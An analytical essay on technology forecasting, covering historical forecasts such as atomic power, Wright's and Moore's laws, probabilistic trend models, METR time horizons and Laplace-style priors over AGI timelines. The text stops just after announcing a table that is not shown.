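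| Atomic power | Ernest Rutherford, 1904: a little matter would yield enormous energy if anyone could control its release | 1942, first reactor | 38 years |
| Electronic television | Alan Campbell Swinton, 1908: cathode-ray tubes in both camera and receiver | 1927, first transmitted image | 19 years |
| Worldwide satellite relays | Arthur C. Clarke, 1945: three satellites in fixed positions above the equator | 1964, first satellite in such a position | 19 years |

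The rocket and satellite examples come from *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI admits that it chose them to make its point. Four successes don't show how many similar descriptions came to nothing. Finding that out would take a systematic count.

None of these people had invented the technology they described. Campbell Swinton told an audience in 1911 that his television was only an idea and would need a great deal of experiment. Clarke expected his satellites to be crewed space stations.

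Physicists worked through the grades for atomic energy over nearly forty years, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) describe in detail in *Nuclear Fission*. Rutherford named the function in his 1904 textbook. In a lecture in November 1915, his former colleague Frederick Soddy estimated the performance, saying that a pound of matter could release as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. Soddy added that the energy was there but that nobody yet knew how to release it. His estimate was much too low, since splitting every atom in a pound of uranium-235 releases about as much energy as 8,000 tons of TNT.

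The physicist Leo Szilard worked out much of the principle of the nuclear reactor years before one existed. In 1933 he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934, but he didn't know which element would work and wrongly thought that beryllium might. By the end of 1938 he was ready to give up, and he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later, after learning that neutrons can split uranium atoms, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his request. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

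Before the discovery of fission, physicists had spent decades discussing what atomic energy might do, but most of them had missed how anyone would get it. Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone had speculated about splitting heavy atoms, although physicists already had measurements implying that it would release energy. When Niels Bohr heard the explanation of fission, he struck his forehead and exclaimed that they had all been fools not to see it before.

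Fiction provides even more striking examples, but they are weaker evidence. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). In its first chapter, *The New Source of Energy*, a scientist learns to tap the energy of atoms in 1933, and practical uses follow twenty years later. Those dates are surprisingly accurate, though Wells's bombs go on exploding for days, unlike real ones. But as one reader commented under the forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, pulp science fiction writers published so many varied stories that one could find a match for almost any invention.

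### Discoveries nobody was looking for

Nobody in 1890 could have forecast X-rays, because nobody had the concept. The physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895, when he was passing electricity through a glass tube wrapped in black card and noticed a coated screen glowing nearby. He called them "X-rays" because he didn't know what they were.

A surgeon in 1890 could, however, have forecast that surgeons would be able to see a broken bone without cutting the patient open. Colleagues might have thought the forecast absurd, but they would have understood it, and it came true in early 1896. Arthur observes that some inventors start from a need and others from a newly discovered effect. X-ray photography started from an effect, but it met a need that doctors had always had.

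Rescher's own example of an unforeseen discovery is Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera around 1880. As Rescher tells it, Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weakened culture. They fell ill but recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later injected them with a fresh culture that would have killed an ordinary chicken. Historians who have studied Pasteur's notebooks doubt that luck played so large a part. Pasteur's discovery is also a weaker example than X-rays because the basic idea was already familiar. Edward Jenner had protected people from smallpox in 1796 by infecting them with the milder cowpox. Pasteur added a way of weakening a microbe in the laboratory, which belongs to the principle and the design.

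### Two failed denials

Röntgen discovered X-rays sixteen months after Albert Michelson's famous speech about the state of physics. Michelson was more careful in that speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, than his reputation suggests. He first warned that it is "never safe" to say physics has no more marvels in store, then judged it probable that physicists had established most of the grand underlying principles. The flat claim that they had found all the more important laws, which noah and others date to 1894, comes from a book he published in 1903. By then physicists had also discovered radioactivity and the electron, so he had apparently become more confident even as evidence against his view accumulated.

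Michelson was partly right to expect new discoveries to come from more precise measurement. Precise measurements of heat radiation led Max Planck to the first step of quantum theory in 1900. But Michelson didn't expect such measurements to overthrow established laws.

In *Available Energy*, Robert Millikan (1928), who had won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron, mistakenly concluded that most atoms have no energy to give up and that the radioactive ones are too rare to matter. He based his argument on Einstein's equation E = mc² and new measurements of atomic weights. An atom can release energy by breaking up only if the pieces weigh less in total than the atom did. According to the measurements, no element with an atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by throwing out an alpha particle (the nucleus of a helium atom), and such elements make up more than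 99% of all matter. Millikan suggested that nature or God had wisely included some "fool-proof features".

Millikan's argument about alpha particles was sound, but his conclusion covered atomic energy of every kind. Uranium can also release energy by splitting in two after it absorbs a neutron, a particle nobody identified until 1932. Badash and colleagues point out that even 1% of the Earth's crust is a very large amount of material. They also accuse Millikan of ignoring fusion, which isn't quite fair. He discussed the formation of helium from hydrogen at length, but he thought high temperatures and densities prevented it. He therefore concluded that it did not happen in stars, when in fact it powers them.

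Rescher's trade-off helps explain why such denials are risky. "Nobody will ever get useful energy from atoms" is a stronger claim than it sounds, because it rules out alpha decay, fission, fusion and every method still undiscovered. A forecast of success is correct if even one method works. Denials are safer when they have limits. Rutherford called talk of atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, but he was talking about what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", and he was right about that.

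Rescher cites Millikan to show that even the best-qualified people are poor at forecasting science, but he misdates the book by Soddy that Millikan was answering. He dates the book, which speculated about atomic bombs, to 1950, five years after the United States dropped two of them. Soddy's *Science and life* came out in 1920 and includes the 1915 lecture. Millikan dismissed Soddy's "hobgoblin" of dangerous atomic energy in *Alleged Sins of Science* (1930). The correct dating makes Soddy's forecast more impressive, because he described the release of atomic energy 23 years before anyone discovered fission.

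### The thinking machine

Researchers also described AI long before they knew how to build it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machines by typed conversation. He suggested that a machine would pass if, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator had no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. Their proposal described what AI should do, and Turing had also specified how well it should do it. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, not backed by a survey, that very few prominent intellectuals of the time thought general AI feasible.

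Some of the principle was known too. Turing suggested teaching a machine as one teaches a child, and the Dartmouth proposal discussed networks of artificial neurons. But many leading researchers over the next few decades wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols instead. The language models that now hold conversations and prove theorems mostly use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Much of their ability comes from being trained to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Claude Shannon, who later co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, measured in 1951 how well people guess the next letter of an English text, but he was studying the statistics of English and wasn't suggesting a way to build a thinking machine.

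So the people of the 1950s could say what a conversing machine would do without describing the method that eventually worked.

### What known physics permits

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for describing future technology by calculation. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, a design of this kind leads to an understanding of what future manufacturers could produce, rather than to a product as in standard engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his example of large space rockets, which nobody could build early in the twentieth century. But engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, so those who studied the question were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

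The central calculation uses Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after burning the fuel. Reaching a low orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and gravity during the climb. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 4 kilometres per second, so m₀ must be e², or about 7.4, times m₁. A rocket with that ratio is hard to build but plausible. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to e⁸, or nearly 3,000.

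A calculation like this gives a lower bound on what people will be able to do. If a design obeys known physics and would reach a certain performance, the best possible technology must reach at least that performance. Later discoveries may lead to better designs, but they won't stop the first one from working unless they reveal a mistake in it. The method doesn't give an upper bound. Tsiolkovsky was right about gunpowder, but anyone who concluded that no solid fuel could reach orbit would have been wrong. Chemists developed better solid fuels, and in 1961 a rocket that used only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit.

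The bound is only as reliable as the design. Drexler argues that future factories could build things with atomic precision. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law allows this. But Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether it is feasible.

Hanson mainly objects that the method reveals very little about how soon anything will happen. He guessed that engineers had come 10–30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, his percentages give about 60 to 240 more years. Drexler's physics would be equally consistent with progress that slowed tenfold and took millennia. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly reports that past futurists tended to judge feasibility well but were often too optimistic about dates.

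### Adding AI to the calculation

One reader replied to Hanson that a century or two sounded right if human minds did the work, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could speed it up. Epoch AI wants researchers to estimate by how much. Its essay quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research. But it argues that people have thought much less about how hard particular technologies are to develop, which matters just as much for the timing.

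The essay proposes a three-step procedure. A researcher first picks a technology and defines it concretely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. The researcher then makes explicit assumptions about how capable the AI is, how many copies of it there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. Finally, the researcher estimates the time or resources these AIs would need, and varies the assumptions to see how the estimate changes. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks.

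The result is a conditional forecast, so it can be no better than its assumptions about AI. Epoch AI argues that forecasters can set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, even if they can no more predict its behaviour than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Suppose someone could show that a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years. Then a billion much smarter AIs could surely build it too, and forecasters could conclude this without knowing how those AIs think.

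This works when the answer is yes. If the billion expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed by a route nobody has considered, so treating the failure as a limit would repeat Millikan's mistake. Epoch AI claims only that a no would help people identify exactly what they disagree about. Even a yes doesn't mean the AIs would build the thing, since they might never be given the materials, for example.

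The chess comparison also leaves room for some forecasts. A beginner can't name the grandmaster's next move, but can confidently forecast that the grandmaster will beat another beginner. The beginner has forecast the function (winning) without the design (the moves). Such forecasts depend on the position, since even a grandmaster can't win with only a king, and a beginner who knows the rules can see that. Similarly, whether a superintelligence could build a near-light-speed spacecraft depends on physics and on how much building and testing the job requires, and people can study both without predicting the superintelligence's moves.

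## Can progress be extrapolated when the inventions behind it are unknown?

Hanson complained that Drexler's method could use physics to show what people could build but not how soon they would build it. Forecasters who want dates usually extrapolate trends. They take a measured quantity, such as the cost of a solar panel, and project it forward at its past rate of change, without naming the inventions that will keep the cost falling. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year, on average, between 1980 and 2013. Someone could have forecast that in 1980 without knowing how manufacturers would slice silicon in 2005.

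A forecast that extrapolates past progress predicts the combined effect of many discoveries without specifying what they will be, so Popper's argument that nobody can anticipate tomorrow's knowledge doesn't rule it out. But the forecaster assumes that useful discoveries will keep arriving at about the same pace, and sometimes they don't. Coal cost about as much in the 2010s as in 1890 after adjusting for inflation, and American nuclear power became two or three times more expensive over its history, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015).

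### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when the cost is falling. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

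Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time cumulative production (the total number built so far) doubled. In symbols,

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where a and w are constants for the technology. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. The difference matters to governments. If Wright's law describes the real cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. If only time matters, it might as well wait.

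Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20% with every doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. The cost then also falls by 20% every two years, so both laws fit perfectly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law came close because the production of almost everything in the sample had grown roughly exponentially. A formula that combined the two laws fitted the old data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

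Wars offer a better test, because governments suddenly order some products in quantities far above trend. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that a study of the Second World War found that extra demand lowered prices, as Wright's law implies, but that a simple exponential trend predicted prices about as well.

### A random walk with drift

Moore's law by itself gives a single line into the future and no margin of error. Farmer and Lafond turned it into a probability forecast, in four steps:

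1. Take the logarithm of the cost in each year, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a constant step down.
2. Assume that each year's step is the drift μ plus a random shock with standard deviation s. The shocks are permanent, so one bad year raises the whole of the later path.
3. Estimate μ as the average of the last m yearly steps.
4. Start from today's cost and continue the average step for t years.

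This forecast can go wrong in two ways. The first is that new shocks will accumulate, and the variance of t independent shocks is s² × t. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, because shocks affected the past record as well. The variance of that estimate is s²/m, and since the forecaster repeats the same mistake in every one of the t years, it contributes s² × t²/m. In the simplest form of the model, the variance of the forecast is therefore

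s² × (t + t²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the historical record. For longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend's true slope.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means using only old data to forecast what followed. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, leaving 53. They used six years of data at a time to forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs, with one unusually good year tending to follow another. After they added a single correction for this, the same for all the technologies, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

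This is good evidence that the model's error margins are realistic, though the test makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond rejected 13 technologies, nuclear power among them, after looking at the whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies would go on improving. There is also little long-range evidence. A 20-year hindcast from six years of data needs a 26-year record, and only nine of the 53 records are that long, including one for American milk. Beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

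### What the formula gives at 5 and 20 years

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 a year and s = 0.15 for solar panels. If the record for a technology with these values covers 20 yearly changes, a forecast 5 years ahead has a variance of 0.0225 × (5 + 25/20), or about 0.14, and a standard deviation of about 0.38. For 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 400/20), or 0.90, and the standard deviation is 0.95. The table converts these forecasts back into costs, as percentages of today's. The lower two rows include the correction for shocks that come in runs.

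| Forecast | Median cost | Standard deviation (log) | Rough 95% range | Chance of costing more than today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, simple | 61% | 0.38 | 29% to 128% | 9% |
| 20 years, simple | 14% | 0.95 | 2% to 90% | 2% |
| 5 years, corrected | 61% | 0.49 | 23% to 162% | 15% |
| 20 years, corrected | 14% | 1.28 | 1% to 177% | 6% |

The 20-year forecast is almost useless for anyone who needs to know the size of the fall, since even in the simple version the top of the range is more than forty times the bottom. But it is more informative about the direction than the 5-year forecast, because the expected fall grows in proportion to time, while the spread at first grows only with the square root of time.

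Solar panel prices have since provided a small test. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and continuing the trend from there gives about $0.30 for 2023. The actual price was about $0.26, in 2020 dollars, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer. This is only one success, and solar panels were already well known for getting cheaper.

Other tests have given more mixed results. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) based a version of the model on Wright's law and found that it worked reasonably well on 51 products. Their hindcasts, however, used actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021) compared both kinds of model with expert estimates for six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual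 2019 costs much more often than the experts' did. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every case, the opposite of the error in Farmer and Lafond's long hindcasts.

Progress can also be faster than past trends suggest. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, rocket launch costs have followed Wright's law closely since Sputnik, but around 2010 they began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative output. A forecast based on earlier data would have been too pessimistic.

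### Trends made of other trends

A trend can slow down even if the processes behind it don't change. Suppose a machine costs $100, half for parts and half for installation. Parts get 10% cheaper every year, while the cost of installation stays the same. In the first year the total falls by 5%. Twenty years later the parts cost about $6, installation still costs $50, and the total is falling by only about 1% a year.

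Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the remaining costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen at all, perhaps because bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar panels have stayed much the same size, and both the panels and their installation have become about 12% cheaper each year, so they expect solar power to reach about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. In 1980, solar power cost more than ten times as much as wind power, and a forecaster who looked only at total costs would have had no reason to expect wind to stop getting cheaper first.

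The same work shows where the forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law must eventually diverge. At present rates of growth, wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Their growth has to slow before then, and under Wright's law their costs will fall more slowly as a result. On plausible assumptions about future production, this raises the forecast cost of solar power in 2050 to between $12 and $15. The difference between the two forecasts is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

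### Laws and trends

Someone could accept all these results and still object that a trend isn't a law. Popper drew this distinction in *The Poverty of Historicism*. A law of nature holds everywhere and always, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper complained that historicists believed in "absolute trends", which depend on no conditions and carry society along whatever anyone does. He accused them of a poverty of imagination because they could not picture their favourite trend ending.

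Masrani uses the distinction against AI forecasts in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravity will still hold then. Climate scientists can rely on the greenhouse effect and on the physics of how much water vapour warm air can hold. In Masrani's view, people who forecast advanced AI have only trends, and trends stop. A child who is one foot tall at one and two feet at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

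Masrani was replying to Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". Daniel said that climate forecasts depend on trends too. Physics gives a range for how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but that amount depends on future batteries, solar cells and politics. All of these are unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore the climate. AI forecasters can likewise say that if Moore's law continues, computing power equal to a human brain's will cost a given amount by a given year. When critics objected that nobody had ever observed human-level AI, Daniel answered that nobody had observed six degrees of global warming either.

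Daniel seems to be right, although the difference in degree is large. A forecast of the climate in 2100 has to include a forecast of the cost of solar power, and *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most energy models overestimated that cost for years. But climate scientists have a physical law that connects emissions to warming, and AI forecasters have nothing as firm. The "scaling laws" that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as its size, data and computing power grow. Nobody has derived them from physics, and they could fail at a larger scale, so Popper would presumably have called them trends rather than laws.

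Masrani also concedes more than "trends stop" suggests. The essay allows extrapolation as long as nobody takes it arbitrarily far, and in an appendix Masrani is also sceptical of many climate predictions for 80 or 100 years ahead. The remaining disagreement is about how far is too far, and Farmer and Lafond offer a way to answer that with numbers. Some of the trends in their 53 records broke, which increased the measured errors and so widened the forecast ranges. In effect, the forecaster has imagined the trend stopping, which Popper thought historicists couldn't do. But the ranges don't account for a kind of break that none of the 53 technologies went through.

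Masrani went too far in calling the prediction "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The term is loose, but the distinction between laws and trends shows only that such a forecast is uncertain.

### Adams and Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams made the mistake that Popper described. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, written in 1909, Adams divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, would be the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the mechanical phase to the 300 years from 1600 to 1900. The electrical phase would then last about 17 years and the next, "ethereal" phase about four, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase lasted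 a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

That date is an arithmetical accident, though a reader who has watched AI since 2025 may find it uncanny. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit used. If Adams had counted the 300 years as 3,600 months, the square root would have been 60 months, and the electrical phase would have lasted five years instead of 17.

Adams did better when he had a quantity to measure. In his autobiography he observed that world coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Another century at that rate would have multiplied it by about 1,000. It actually increased about sixfold by 2000, so extrapolating the trend would have got the direction right but the size badly wrong, as in the 20-year rows of the table above.

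The inventor Ray Kurzweil had better data for his "law of accelerating returns", which he set out in a 2001 essay of that name. He argued that each generation of technology helps people to build the next, so the rate of progress keeps rising. His main evidence was the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. That number rose throughout the twentieth century as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, adopting a new technology whenever the old one approached its limits.

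This record is probably the best example of a trend continuing after the inventions behind it were replaced. Nobody in 1900 could have named the transistor, but the curve kept rising. Farmer and Lafond mention studies of computing over long periods that found improvement faster than exponential, as Kurzweil's law implies, and suggest that Moore's law may be a fair approximation only for 50 years or less.

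A long trend in one technology is a weak basis for a law of technology in general. Engineers made aircraft faster for six decades, but airliners stopped getting faster in the 1960s. Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Unlike his AI forecasts, which give dates, that claim can't be checked because it has no usable unit of progress.

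### Trends in AI

AI has no equivalent of dollars per watt, so researchers have had to construct their own measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recounts its March 2025 finding that the best models' horizon had grown smoothly since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

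This trend is a fragile basis for a forecast to 2040. If the yearly changes behave as in Farmer and Lafond's simple model, then with m = 6 and t = 15 the variance is s² × (15 + 37.5), and more than 70% of it comes from uncertainty about the slope. The central forecast also goes beyond what anyone could measure. Starting from five hours in late 2025, doubling every seven months for fifteen years leads to tasks that would take one person about 140,000 working years. Nobody could time a human expert on such a task, so the measure would become meaningless long before 2040, whatever happened to the models.

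Over short periods, extrapolating the trend has so far underestimated progress. In early 2026 a METR researcher noted that the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher made forecasts with these figures in mind, but about a month later already thought the forecasts were much too conservative, and explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Later that year METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

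Forecasters therefore face a difficult choice about how much past data to use. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer records gave smaller errors, which is a reason to use all the data since 2019. But if AI has begun to speed up its own development, the earlier data come from a process that no longer exists. Forecasts also depend on whether AI research has an equivalent of wind power's installation costs, a part of the work that doesn't get faster. METR observed no such bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

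The measurements have become less certain. METR's revised set includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed human experts on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit of the margin of error for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. As models solve more of the tasks, the results depend more on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

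Epoch AI avoids dependence on one set of tasks by combining many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method treats tests rather as examiners treat exam questions. Each model m has an ability C, each test b has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the sets of models that have taken different tests overlap, researchers can place an easy test from 2021 and a hard one from 2026 on the same scale, even if no model gets an informative score on both.

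Ho and colleagues used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) to estimate how quickly algorithms improve. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, drew a similar conclusion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

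If Kaplan is right, Popper's argument applies to the largest part of AI progress. Forecasters can estimate future computing power from chip orders and building plans, but better algorithms are new knowledge, so anyone who extrapolates AI's abilities is relying mostly on ideas that nobody has had yet. Someone who extrapolated the cost of computing in 1940 would have relied just as much on future ideas, and their forecast would have been good.

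### From a score to an ability

A trend can sometimes be used to predict something that nobody has yet observed. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't getting cheaper. At a drift of −0.10, solar's cost falls to a third in ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years, so by 2024 solar would have an even chance of being the cheaper of the two. The forecast works because the threshold, the rival's cost, is known in advance and is in the same units as the trend.

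AI scores rarely come with such a threshold. Nobody knows what score on Epoch's index a model needs before it can run a laboratory or manage a company's accounts. Forecasting either ability from the score requires evidence that the two have risen together in tested models, and some reason to think they will keep doing so at scores no model has reached.

Progress is easiest to extrapolate to longer tasks of a familiar kind. A month of software work is about 167 hours, roughly five doublings from a time horizon of five hours. That takes about three years at one doubling every seven months, or 20 months at one every four. The forecaster still has to assume that a month-long project resembles a string of shorter tasks, though it may also involve finding out what the customer wants or noticing in the third week that the plan was wrong. The time horizon is much weaker evidence about work other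 than software.

Recent comparisons with real work give some reason for caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks at work than METR's trend suggests. It also argues that the gap is widening, since the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. One likely reason is that a benchmark needs tasks a computer can mark, and these are tidier than most jobs. Five months is a very short record, and Anthropic had not published comparable data,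 so the difference in slope may not last.

A forecaster could test the connection directly with a hindcast. They would use models released up to the end of 2025 to estimate how success at some real job rose with the score, then predict which 2026 models could do the job. They would compare these predictions with a baseline forecast that no new model could do it. The test needs at least a few models that succeed. If every model fails, as in Hong's comparison, the score needed to do the job could be just above today's highest or far above it.

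## How do forecasters allow for possibilities nobody has thought of?

Error margins based on past trends don't cover new kinds of surprise, and a list of scenarios leaves out whatever its author never imagined. Forecasters have several ways to allow for such unknown unknowns, but none can identify the surprise in advance, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

### Counting past surprises

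In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study of reasoning about unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist facing a simplified version of this decision. The conservationist expects the moth either to eat the cactus or to leave it alone, and never considers that it might eat native plants. The real moth got rid of the cactus. But some other animals Australians brought in to control pests became pests themselves, most famously the cane toad.

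The conservationist could have allowed for unforeseen harm by counting how often past introductions of foreign species had caused it. Those introductions form a reference class, and the share that caused unforeseen harm is the base rate. If 20 out of 100 had done so, 20% would be a sensible first estimate of the chance that the moth would too, even for someone with no idea what might go wrong.

This assumes that the next case will resemble the earlier ones, and forecasters have to choose which earlier ones to count. A moth that eats only cactus is less risky than a toad that eats almost anything, so counting only species with narrow diets would give a lower base rate. But that rate would also be less reliable because it would be based on fewer cases.

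Both difficulties are severe for AI. Steele and Stefánsson think history gives good reason to expect surprises from new technology, since early industrialists, for example, had no idea they would change the climate. But it's unclear whether AI belongs with steam power and electricity, with ordinary software, or in a class of its own. The history of technology strongly suggests that AI will have important effects that nobody has thought of, but it gives much weaker support to any particular probability for such effects.

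### Seventy years without success

An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but using that as the forecast would imply that nothing ever happens for the first time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, and put the chance of another sunrise at (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

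Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied a more general version of this rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew how long researchers had been trying without success, but nothing about how close the researchers were.

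In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, then adds n real years of failure. The chance of failing again next year is (b + n)/(b + n + 1), the chance of failing the year after that is (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next k years is

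k / (b + n + k)

Laplace's rule sets b to 1. AI researchers have been trying since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so n is now 70. For the next ten years, the formula gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is far too optimistic for an ambitious research project. Under the rule, the Dartmouth researchers would have had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a trial, rather than each year, would have raised the ten-year chance to 99%. He therefore prefers a much larger b. His central choice is 299, which makes the chance of success in the first year 1 in 300 and lowers the chance for the next ten years to 2.6%.

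A comment under Epoch AI's 2022 explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objects that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense and calls the method useless. But b has a meaning that doesn't depend on the first year. It is the number of years within which the forecaster would have expected an even chance of success at the start, since setting n to 0 and k to b gives one half. Someone who chooses 299 would have given even odds, in 1956, on AGI by 2255. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of yearly draws. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances in these models came within a factor of two of the simple model's.

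To choose b, Davidson used several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list left out failures, he gave both an optimistic estimate of 1 in 50 for the first year and a conservative one of 1 in 300. The best data came from well-known mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which were solved per year, but he doubted that solving a conjecture was much like building AGI. That rate also comes from a time when only people worked on conjectures.

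The table applies these values to the ten years from the end of 2026 and varies the year when serious attempts began. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers started trying to represent reasoning in symbols.

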